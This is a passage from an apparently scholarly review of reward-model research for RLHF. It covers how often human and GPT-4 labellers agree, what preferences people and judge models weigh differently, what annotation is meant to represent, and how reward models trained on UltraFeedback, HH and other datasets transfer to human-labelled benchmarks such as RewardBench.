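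Let $m$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer in a pair, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Two independent labellers agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one. The probability of this is

$$m^2+(1-m)^2=\frac{1+(2m-1)^2}{2}.$$

Write $d=2m-1$ for the popular answer's lead. It is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree. If $A$ is the average agreement rate over all pairs, then

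$$A=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[d^2]=2A-1.$$

The best possible reward model picks the popular answer every time. It matches a random labeller with probability $m=(1+d)/2$, so its average accuracy is $(1+\mathbb{E}[d])/2$. The agreement rate gives the average of $d^2$ but not the average of $d$. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average can't be lower than the average of its square. It also can't be higher than $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}$, because a variance is never negative. Therefore

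$$A\;\le\;\text{best possible accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For $A=0.63$, the square root is about 0.51, and the best possible accuracy lies between 63% and 75.5%.

The limit on a model's accuracy would be 63% if people all agreed on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 74%, because a perfect model would get all of the first group right and half of the second. The limit would be 75.5% if people split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair. Real data presumably mixes easy and hard pairs, which would put the limit somewhere in between.

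With three options, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of $(1+\sqrt{6A-2})/3$. The students agreed with one another 56.1% of the time, so the best possible judge would match a single student's verdict between 56% and 72% of the time. GPT-4's 59.7% falls inside that range, so the students' disagreement with one another could explain most or only part of their disagreement with GPT-4.

The upper bound depends on the labellers being interchangeable, but Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers were two different groups. If the crowdworkers all had the same preferences and the researchers disagreed with them on 37% of pairs, agreement between the groups would still be 63%, yet a model could predict the crowdworkers perfectly. The lower bound still holds, because a model that copied the researchers would match the crowdworkers on 63% of pairs.

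This extreme case is unlikely. Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if the model had learned tastes that the two groups shared and had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' individual choices. However, the worker who labelled an HH pair had also written the conversation and knew what they wanted from it, while a researcher had to guess, and this difference could still matter.

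The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only about 320 comparisons. The true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%, which would put the upper bound between 70% and 80%. The preference model was several points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set, so the upper bound for HH as a whole may be higher. A reward model that scores in the low 70s on HH may therefore be close to the upper bound or several points below it.

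Liu and colleagues also describe a version of their model in which labellers sometimes choose at random. If both groups had done this on 10% of pairs, the upper bound would still be 75.5% for matching the recorded labels, but it would rise to 78% for matching the choices people make when they pay attention.

### What people and models weigh differently

An agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements are random or follow a pattern that a reward model would learn.

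Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked for such patterns in 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a request to two models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the site and analyses the quality of its votes. Li and colleagues left out ties and longer conversations, and balanced the sample across eleven kinds of request, such as coding, advice and unsafe requests. They then had 32 language models judge the same pairs. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the team showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

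To find out what drove the choices, they compared the two answers in each pair on 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity, length and the number of severe errors. They measured length by counting words and had GPT-4-Turbo assess the rest. A property $i$ counted as $\phi_i=+1$ if the first answer did better on it, $-1$ if it did worse and $0$ if the two were equal. They then fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ for each property and each judge:

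$$P(\text{first answer wins})=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{29}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big).$$

$\sigma(\alpha_i)$ is the chance that an answer wins when it does better on property $i$ and the two answers are otherwise equal. A value of 50% means the property doesn't affect the judge's choice. Most of the fitted models predicted their judge's choices with about 80% accuracy.

The table gives this chance for an answer with fewer errors, averaged over all kinds of request.

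| Judge | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of the other 31 models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. One reason for caution is that GPT-4-Turbo was both a judge and the annotator that identified the errors. When it preferred answers with fewer severe errors, it was preferring answers in which it had itself found fewer. Four of the researchers agreed with 85.1% of the errors it had listed, so the judgement was only partly circular. Still, people scored only 2.4 points below the highest of the other models, while GPT-4-Turbo scored almost 11 points above that model. GPT-4-Turbo may have been better at noticing errors, or the method may have favoured it.

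Other differences depended on the request. When a user had expressed an opinion, people gave the most weight to whether the answer supported that opinion, and GPT-4-Turbo to whether the answer avoided severe errors. When a request contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo gave the most weight to correcting it, and people to relevance. For unsafe requests, harmlessness was among the three properties that people valued least. People also tended to dislike answers in which a model admitted its limits. For creative writing and everyday tasks, however, the same three properties ranked highest for both people and GPT-4-Turbo.

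Models of similar size had similar preferences, regardless of how their developers had trained them. Two AI labellers can therefore agree because they share a bias, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than a person is. Li and colleagues also showed that fitting a model's answers to a judge's preferences raised the model's scores, while adding properties that the judge disfavoured lowered them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a scale of 0 to 100, scores moved by up to 31.9 points.

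Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested newer judges on 5,000 other requests from Chatbot Arena. Their six judges included GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. They assumed that people and models respond to the same underlying preference, but that features of the answers, such as length, can shift a model's judgement:

$$Z_{\text{model}}=\beta Z_{\text{human}}+\gamma^{\top}X.$$

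Here $Z_{\text{human}}$ and $Z_{\text{model}}$ measure how strongly people and the model prefer one answer over the other, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. $X$ lists the differences in features, and $\gamma$ measures how much each feature shifts the model's preference relative to people's.

All six judges gave less weight than people did to length and creativity, and more to bold text. For GPT-4.1, a length difference of one standard deviation produced a shift of −0.54. Leaving ties aside, if the judge would otherwise be equally likely to pick either answer given people's preferences, this shift reduces the chance that it picks the longer one to 37%.

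The finding on length is compatible with the common view that judge models favour long answers, because a judge can favour them and still do so less than Chatbot Arena's users do. Maia Polo and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-4-Turbo. They suggest that earlier work reached a different conclusion because it compared models' overall scores instead of individual pairs. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that length was among people's three favourite properties for advice, conversation and knowledge questions, but was not among GPT-4-Turbo's for any of these.

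It isn't clear how far these tastes apply to other people. Maia Polo and colleagues note that many Chatbot Arena users come to play with the models, which would explain why they reward creativity. The team found no significant difference between people and models on technical requests alone, but the smaller sample made differences harder to detect. They also analysed existing answers without altering any feature, so the shifts are associations and may have other causes.

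*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 62.9% overall agreement between Chatbot Arena votes and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Current models are far more capable and should detect more errors. But users disagree with each other, which limits how often any model can agree with individual users, and a more capable model's preferences about length or humour aren't necessarily closer to people's.

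### Who is wrong when they disagree

Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the students gave different verdicts on coding, mathematics and logic problems, so they had an expert work out the correct answers. The expert's overall shares of wins, ties and losses were close to the students', which suggests that GPT-4 was the less accurate judge. But the sample may have been as small as 19 problems, judging by the percentages, and the students and the expert could have reached similar totals while disagreeing about individual pairs. Li and colleagues' results suggest that people are more likely than models to overlook a serious error, so neither kind of labeller is reliably better on facts.

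An example from Bai and colleagues is harder to settle. A user asks how the US presidential election works. One reply admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other confidently explains the Electoral College but gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers had marked the honest reply as better, but the preference models strongly preferred the wrong one. This may be partly because people wrote both replies, while the preference models had learned only from model-written text.

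Whether the preference models failed here depends on what their training labels are supposed to represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may *extend* the designers' judgement by choosing as the designers would, provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community prefers, or have the *authority* to decide because they represent the public.

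Coyne argues that it makes sense to check whether labellers agree when they extend the designers' judgement or provide evidence about facts, because in both cases their labels should converge on a standard. The check is inappropriate when labellers represent people's preferences or have the authority to decide, since their disagreement may be something the data should record.

The same distinction affects how to interpret the results when a model trained on GPT-4's labels fails on human-labelled data. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

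| What the human label represents | Example | What would count as failed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | Whether the assistant should sound excited or neutral | The model departs from the designers' own choices |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a medication dose is correct | The model prefers the false answer, whatever the labellers chose |
| Evidence about what people prefer | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable | The model's predictions don't match the share of people on each side |
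| The public's authority to decide | Whether the assistant should take a stance on a political controversy | The model departs from what a representative group decided |

The preference models rewarded false statements on the election question, which is a failure if the label is evidence about a fact. If the label is evidence about what people prefer, whether the models failed depends on which reply people would choose, and many might well choose the confident one. But someone who asks how an election works presumably wants correct numbers. If they choose the inaccurate reply because they missed the mistake, their choice is poor evidence even of what they want.

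People who prefer a longer or livelier answer, by contrast, would usually still prefer it after learning more facts. If a model trained on GPT-4's labels disagrees with people about length or tone, it has failed to learn what they want. Pairwise accuracy treats this the same as a disagreement caused by people missing an error, although in that case the human-labelled test understates how good the model is.

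Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how divided people are. If 60% of people prefer an answer, a model that represents their preferences should give that answer a probability of about 0.6, not 0.99, but both predictions count as correct. Researchers can check the probabilities even with one label per pair by grouping pairs with similar predictions and counting how often people chose the answer the model rated higher. With this method, Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness data predicted these shares very well, while models trained on both halves of HH were slightly underconfident. These tests used data of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show whether the probabilities would be accurate on another dataset.

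Methods for cleaning preference data often treat labels as evidence of quality. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores answers in several ways, such as by their similarity to a GPT-4o answer, and flags labels that don't fit the scores as possible mistakes. This can catch misclicks, but it can also flag labels from people who like a different kind of answer. Removing those labels would make the human data more like the machine's.

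Coyne places HH in the evidence category because Anthropic relied on the crowdworkers' own judgement. With so few workers, it is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. AI feedback is more mixed. Coyne says that in *Constitutional AI*, the written principles extend the designers' judgement, while the model that applies them draws on the moral views and community standards in its training text. UltraFeedback's scoring guides seem to work the same way.

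The labellers of the two datasets were therefore doing different tasks, so they would still sometimes disagree even if they made no mistakes.

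## Cross-dataset tests of reward models

GPT-4 and people often disagree about which of two responses is better. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels could still learn much of what people want, because it is trained on hundreds of thousands of them. The simplest way to test this is to measure the model's accuracy on human-labelled datasets.

The best-known tests date from 2023 and 2024 and used language models that are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current reward model could achieve. The tests are still worth studying because the researchers named the preference datasets they trained on, so readers can see where each reward model did well and whether it had been trained on similar data.

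### From UltraFeedback to four human-labelled datasets

Cui and colleagues built their reward models on Meta's LLaMA2-13B. They trained one of them on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets with human labels. Anthropic Helpful is the helpful part of HH. OpenAI Summarization contains short summaries, many of them of Reddit posts. Stanford SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) uses Reddit users' votes to decide which of two comments counts as better. OpenAI WebGPT contains longer answers to questions, written with the help of a web browser.

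They trained another model on the same UltraFeedback pairs plus human-labelled pairs from Helpful, Summarization and SHP. They left WebGPT out of the training data because it has no standard training-test split.

| Test set | Pairs added from this dataset | Accuracy, UltraFeedback only | Accuracy with human-labelled data added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 118,263 | 66.7% | 71.0% | 4.3 |
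| OpenAI Summarization | 92,858 | 66.8% | 74.0% | 7.2 |
| Stanford SHP | 198,556 | 68.4% | 73.7% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | None | 65.1% | 65.2% | 0.1 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, scored an average of 16.8 points above chance, and the model trained on the larger mixture scored 21.0 points above chance. Training on GPT-4's labels alone therefore achieved about four-fifths of the larger mixture's gain over chance.

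Human-labelled pairs made up 55% of the larger training set (409,677 of 749,702). Training on this set raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points on the three datasets that contributed pairs to it, but by only 0.1 points on WebGPT, which contributed none. If the human-labelled pairs had mainly taught the model what people like in general, accuracy on WebGPT should have risen more.

This pattern suggests that the model mostly learned the conventions of each dataset from its human-labelled pairs. These conventions can conflict. In its guide for the HH workers, Anthropic rejected a reply in which the assistant claimed to have a son who is good with animals. On Reddit, the source of SHP, people write the comments, so a story about one's own son can be a good answer. A model that learns from SHP to favour such stories will do better on SHP, but this is useless or harmful elsewhere.

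Cui and colleagues read the WebGPT result more favourably, as proof that UltraFeedback transfers well. Both readings can be true. Training on UltraFeedback alone did as well on WebGPT as training on the mixture, so the extra human labels did not improve the result there.

### Other reasons why WebGPT might not improve

WebGPT's labels may be hard to predict. Human disagreement limits the accuracy of any reward model, and if the limit for WebGPT is not far above 65%, no amount of extra data would have helped much. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that trained several small reward models on a mixture that included WebGPT. The best known of them, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, was 61.6% accurate on WebGPT pairs held back from training, according to its published description. Four related models scored between 58.7% and 61.1%. All five had trained on WebGPT,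 yet they did worse on it than a model trained only on UltraFeedback. The comparison is rough, because the five models were much smaller than LLaMA2-13B and OpenAssistant tested them on only part of the dataset.

Cui and colleagues also trained a third model on the same mixture of datasets, but with GPT-4's single overall score for UltraFeedback instead of the average of its four separate scores. This model's accuracy on WebGPT dropped 3.2 points to 62.0%, while it lost at most one point on the other three datasets. One would expect this if accuracy on WebGPT depended on the UltraFeedback labels and accuracy on the other datasets depended largely on their own pairs. The overall scores may also have contained the error that Argilla found in late 2023, which gave some bad answers a 10.

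Another possibility is that two effects cancelled out. The human-labelled pairs could have taught the model something general, which helped on WebGPT, and some misleading conventions, which hurt about as much. The totals can't rule this out.

Chance is a weaker explanation. WebGPT has nearly 20,000 comparisons, so the choice of test pairs should shift each score by less than a percentage point. A second training run might have given slightly different results, but a true gain of four or five points would be unlikely to show up as 0.1 points.

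The added data also doesn't seem to have been too remote from WebGPT, since WebGPT's questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and SHP consists of Reddit comments. A better test would add only two of the three human-labelled datasets at a time and measure the effect on the third. If accuracy on SHP rose after the model had trained on Helpful and Summarization but not on SHP, the gain could hardly come from SHP's own conventions.

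### The baselines that UltraFeedback beat

In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the UltraFeedback-only model surpassed the Moss, Ziya and SteamSHP reward models but not the OpenAssistant model. Cui and colleagues nevertheless write that it surpassed all the other open reward models they compared.

| Test set | OpenAssistant model | UltraFeedback only | Did the OpenAssistant model train on this dataset? |
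|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.6% | 66.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI Summarization | 71.8% | 66.8% | Yes |
| Stanford SHP | 53.9% | 68.4% | No |

Cui and colleagues did not report a WebGPT score for the OpenAssistant model because it was trained on that dataset. On the other three datasets, the UltraFeedback-only model has a higher average than the OpenAssistant model (67.3% against 64.4%) but scores lower on two of them.

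The OpenAssistant model was trained on three human-labelled datasets (WebGPT, Summarization and HH) and scored highest on the two of these it was tested on. On SHP, which it had not trained on, it predicted Reddit users' votes barely better than guessing. A model trained on UltraFeedback, which has no human labels, did far better on SHP. The OpenAssistant model's small size (about 0.4 billion parameters) probably explains part of this gap, although the model still scored highest on the familiar datasets.

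OpenAssistant also trained its models on a dataset of machine-written pairs, and all five scored over 99.7% on it. One of them scored 54.3% on HH after training on both datasets. OpenAssistant suspects that the chosen and rejected answers in the machine-written pairs differ in some superficial way that makes them trivial to tell apart. Such a difference would be an extreme case of a dataset convention, which a model can learn almost perfectly without getting better at predicting people's choices.

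The same results show why single scores should be treated with caution. Two versions of the same DeBERTa model scored 55.6% and 69.3% on HH. OpenAssistant says that it trained all its models on the same datasets, so the difference of almost 14 points must come from how the training went.

SteamSHP was an even weaker baseline than its scores suggest, so beating it is not much of an achievement. Most reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. SteamSHP reads both answers together and picks the better one. Cui and colleagues found that on SHP it was right 71.8% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 31.4% when it came second, so it picked the first answer about 70% of the time. Its average accuracy across the two orders was 51.6%. Its developers had trained it on SHP, so a result this close to chance suggests something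 was wrong with the test set-up.

### Transfer in both directions

Cui and colleagues tested transfer only from machine labels to human ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, also tested the reverse. They trained each reward model on HH, Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback, then tested it on all three datasets as well as on WebGPT, Summarization and Nectar, a set of 365,000 pairs that GPT-4 labelled. The table gives their results for Gemma-2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google.

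| Training data | HH | Chatbot Arena | WebGPT | Summarization | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (crowdworkers) | 70.4% | 67.4% | 59.5% | 55.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (site users) | 54.2% | 74.1% | 59.1% | 58.7% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 58.0% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 77.7% | 69.7% |

A reward model trained on HH agreed with GPT-4 on 63.9% of the UltraFeedback pairs, while one trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the crowdworkers on 58.0% of the HH pairs. On UltraFeedback, the HH-trained model's improvement over chance (50%) was half that of the UltraFeedback-trained model. On HH, the UltraFeedback-trained model's improvement over chance was 39% of the HH-trained model's.

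Human labels transferred to the machine-labelled dataset somewhat better than machine labels did to the human-labelled one, but the difference may be due to the test pairs. The two answers in an HH pair come from one family of models and are often very similar, which makes them hard to rank. UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different quality, so even a reward model that only roughly measures answer quality can rank many pairs correctly.

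A small independent result is consistent with this. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, an individual developer's description of a model published on Hugging Face, reports that the OpenAssistant model agreed with GPT-4 on 60.1% of 1,987 UltraFeedback test pairs. The developer's own model, trained on UltraFeedback, agreed on 70.3%. The OpenAssistant model's margin above 50%, the rate expected from guessing, was again about half that of the model trained on UltraFeedback. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* has not been peer reviewed, and its only test on human judgements used 15 pairs, too few to be informative.

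The WebGPT, Summarization and Chatbot Arena columns allow a fairer comparison of HH with UltraFeedback, because people labelled all three datasets and neither the HH-trained model nor the UltraFeedback-trained model had trained on them. The UltraFeedback-trained model was more accurate on each, by 2.7, 7.3 and 7.0 points respectively. The HH-trained model did little better than guessing on Summarization. On Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback-trained model was as accurate as a model trained on Chatbot Arena's own votes, although Chatbot Arena had only about 22,000 pairs to train on.

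The reward model trained on GPT-4's labels thus predicted other people's choices better than the one trained on crowdworkers' labels. This doesn't show that GPT-4 predicts people's preferences better than people do, because the datasets differ in more than who labelled them. UltraFeedback has about three times as many pairs as HH, with prompts from six sources and answers from 17 models. Chatbot Arena also has answers from many models, so UltraFeedback resembles it more than HH does. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the labeller may have had no effect.

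The 58.0% for HH is well below the 66.7% that Cui and colleagues measured on Anthropic Helpful, but their model was more than six times as large. Lin and colleagues also don't specify whether their "HH-RLHF" test set includes the harmlessness pairs, though at 115,000 pairs it is about the size of the helpful part alone. If it does include harmlessness pairs, UltraFeedback would be at a disadvantage, because Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety prompts to it.

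Larger models transferred better. The table compares Gemma-2B with two models of about 7 billion parameters, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy on other datasets is the average over the five datasets the model did not train on.

| Model | Trained on HH: accuracy on HH | Trained on HH: other datasets | Trained on UltraFeedback: accuracy on UltraFeedback | Trained on UltraFeedback: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
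| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 64.1% | 77.5% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 71.7% | 68.3% | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 68.1% | 81.6% | 69.2% |

After training on HH, the larger models were only one or two points more accurate on HH but about four points more accurate elsewhere. Accuracy on HH may have little room to improve because the crowdworkers disagreed with each other, while a larger model has more general knowledge of what a good answer looks like. The averages for the two training sets are close, but they cover different tests, since the HH-trained models were tested on UltraFeedback and the others on HH. The averages for Gemma-2B are also up to one point higher than the individual scores in the paper imply, so small differences are weak evidence.

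Nectar is not entirely new to either group, because its creators took some of its prompts from HH and UltraFeedback. A wider problem, which Lin and colleagues point out, is that nobody outside the companies knows what data these models had already been trained on. An instruction-trained model may have learned from human preferences before it was trained on UltraFeedback, in which case its later accuracy on human labels would not come from GPT-4's labels alone. Cui and colleagues avoided much of this problem by starting from plain LLaMA2-13B instead of Meta's chat version.

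### How DPO's built-in reward transfers

Lin and colleagues mainly aimed to compare the reward from a separately trained reward model with the implicit reward from a model tuned with DPO, which can itself serve as a reward model. The implicit reward for an answer is $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$, which replaces the score in the DPO loss. It is positive if DPO made the answer more likely than it was under the starting model and negative if DPO made it less likely. In theory, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this reward should rank answers the same way as a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

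On test pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally good. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets it was more accurate in 95% of them, and the implicit reward was worse by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. Between UltraFeedback and HH, for example, the implicit reward of Gemma-2B lost 1.2 points in one direction and 3.8 in the other:

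| Transfer | Separate reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback to HH | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| HH to UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 60.1% |

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran tests that changed one thing at a time. In one, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama-3 models write new answers, which GPT-4 then labelled as before. In another, they kept the task and the labellers but changed the texts, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. The separate reward model did better in both tests.

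They suggest that writing a good answer is harder to learn than telling a good answer from a bad one. A separate reward model has to learn only the second skill, whereas the implicit reward depends on how well the model assigns probabilities to whole answers. The implicit reward may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording as well as quality. The experiments don't test this conjecture directly.

The difference also appeared in assistants trained with these rewards. Lin and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B with DPO and then continued for two more rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to every prompt and was then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the scores came from a separate reward model and to 11.1% when they came from the implicit reward.

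### What each dataset teaches

An average over test sets can hide differences in what reward models learn from different datasets. RewardBench shows these differences by reporting results by category. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that RewardBench combines existing collections, such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, to cover chat, reasoning and safety. In many of its pairs, one answer is better by a known standard, such as solving a problem correctly. RewardBench therefore tests whether a reward model works on unfamiliar pairs, but not mainly whether it predicts people's choices.

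Lin and colleagues ran their Gemma-2B reward models on it. "Chat Hard" contains pairs in which the worse answer looks convincing.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 89.3% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 89.6% | 35.9% | 37.7% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% | 83.0% | 69.4% |

The reward models trained on HH and UltraFeedback have almost the same average score, but the HH model is 22 points better on safety and the UltraFeedback model is 13 points better on reasoning. On safety, the UltraFeedback model hardly did better than guessing. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes did much worse than guessing, presumably because the site's users give little weight to harmlessness and often prefer an answer that complies. Chatbot Arena and HH both have human labels, yet their models are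 36 points apart on safety, so the labellers' aims evidently mattered more here than whether they were human.

Shen and colleagues compared HH and UltraFeedback with LMSYS, which contains Chatbot Arena votes, and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They trained reward models starting from OPT with 350 million parameters, TinyLlama with about 1 billion, and the plain and chat versions of Llama2-7B. They also varied the number of training pairs to test whether larger datasets are better.

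When reward models were tested on pairs from the dataset they were trained on, more training data generally helped, but the larger models gained less from each doubling. SafeRLHF gave the highest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. HH was much more repetitive. Some models needed only 10 to 25% of it to reach 95% of their final accuracy, while SafeRLHF required at least half. This fits how Anthropic collected HH, taking about four comparisons from each conversation.

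On RewardBench, more data often made no difference to the scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more. With Llama2-7B-chat, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of the number of pairs. UltraFeedback was also best for chat with the other starting models. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH. They don't name the category, but it is presumably safety. Harmlessness comparisons are a minority of HH's pairs, and Anthropic's collection method produced few examples of an assistant handling a bad request well.

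The two studies agree that UltraFeedback is best for chat but disagree about reasoning. On reasoning, Lin and colleagues found UltraFeedback well ahead of HH, and Shen and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different starting models, but data preparation may also have contributed to the disagreement. Shen and colleagues dropped every example longer than 512 tokens. Cui and colleagues report that a prompt and answer together average about 490 tokens in UltraFeedback, compared with 280 in the helpful part of HH. The filter must therefore have removed a large part of UltraFeedback, probably including many of the long, worked-out answers from which a reward model could learn to judge reasoning.

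### Wrong labels and similar answers

Random labelling errors generally do little harm to reward models, but the effect depends on both the dataset and the starting model. The table shows the share of its best accuracy that each reward model kept, on test pairs from the same dataset, after Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels.

| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
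|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing alone keeps a good part of the best accuracy. If the best accuracy on HH is 72%, about what Lin and colleagues found for models of this size, guessing (50% accuracy) would keep 69% of it. Llama2-7B's 78.9% corresponds to an accuracy of about 57%, so it has lost more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On UltraFeedback, with a best accuracy of around 82%, the same model would reach about 77% and lose only a sixth of its advantage.

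The chat version of Llama2-7B was far more robust to wrong labels on HH, keeping 92.7%. Shen and colleagues note that Meta had already used part of HH to tune it. It had therefore probably been trained on some of the correct labels before the flipped ones. It beat the plain version by 14 points on HH and 6 on SafeRLHF, but by almost nothing on UltraFeedback, and it did slightly worse on LMSYS. One would expect this pattern from earlier training on HH and on safety. However, the plain Llama2-7B also did worse on HH than two much smaller models, so its result may be partly due to a poor training run.

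If a chat model can carry HH's preferences into a new reward model, then in a test of transfer, a reward model that starts from a chat model and trains only on GPT-4's labels may do well on HH partly because of human labels from an earlier stage of training.

Accuracy on HH also tends to be low because many of its pairs contain similar answers. Shen and colleagues measured this similarity by using a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computing the cosine similarity of each pair's lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on equally many random pairs. The less similar pairs often helped OPT-350M but made little difference to models with a billion or more parameters. HH's many similar pairs therefore seem to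 do little harm as training data for larger models. They matter more in a test set, because a reward model has little basis for choosing between near-identical answers. So the fact that an UltraFeedback-trained model scored 58% on HH and 74% on Chatbot Arena doesn't show that GPT-4's preferences are closer to those of Chatbot Arena's users.

Cross-dataset tests can also reveal whether a reward model's probabilities are right. To check this, Shen and colleagues sorted the model's predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by predicted probability and computed the expected calibration error

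$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability in a group and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurred. A Llama2-7B-chat reward model trained on UltraFeedback had an error of 0.183 on RewardBench, so its probabilities were off by 18 percentage points on average. The well-calibrated preference models of Bai and colleagues had faced only pairs like those they trained on. With 30% of the labels flipped, the error on RewardBench fell to 0.086. The wrong labels had made the model less confident, which suggests that it had been too confident before.

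### Tests of newer reward models

By 2025 the best reward models scored so highly on RewardBench that it no longer separated them well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In five of its six categories, each prompt comes with four answers, only one of which is right, and the reward model has to give that one the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

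Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. Much of this drop could come from the new format, in which a model must rank one right answer above three wrong ones. If a model ranks the right answer above any single wrong answer 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the right answer first only $0.9^3\approx73\%$ of the time. The comparisons are actually related because they share the same right answer, so the format alone would cause a smaller drop. Other causes are harder questions and prompts that the models had not seen in training.

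RewardBench 2 uses prompts written by people but deliberately includes almost no human preference labels. Malik and colleagues consider human preferences too subjective a target, so they wanted to test correctness.

| Category | How the benchmark decides which answer is right |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models must agree on whether the answer is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | A program checks the constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
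| Mathematics | The most common result among several answers, with a check by hand |
| Safety | GPT-4o applies written rules, with a check by hand |
| Focus | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | The researchers wrote the questions and checked the answers by hand |

A high score therefore doesn't show that a reward model has learned what people like. Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest score in the 2025 results, 84.1%, ahead of general-purpose models used as judges, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. These scores can't be compared with the 66.7% and 71.0% in Cui and colleagues' table. Of the other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues review, one half of the 2024 Preference Proxy Evaluations is most like the older tests, because it uses new human prompts and measures agreement with human preferences.

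Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork. As in the older tests, each dataset improved only some skills. Skywork helped most with focus and safety, and Tulu with factuality. For every starting model, training on both gave a higher average than training on either alone. In mathematics, however, the starting model mattered far more than the data. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, beat some ten times as large.

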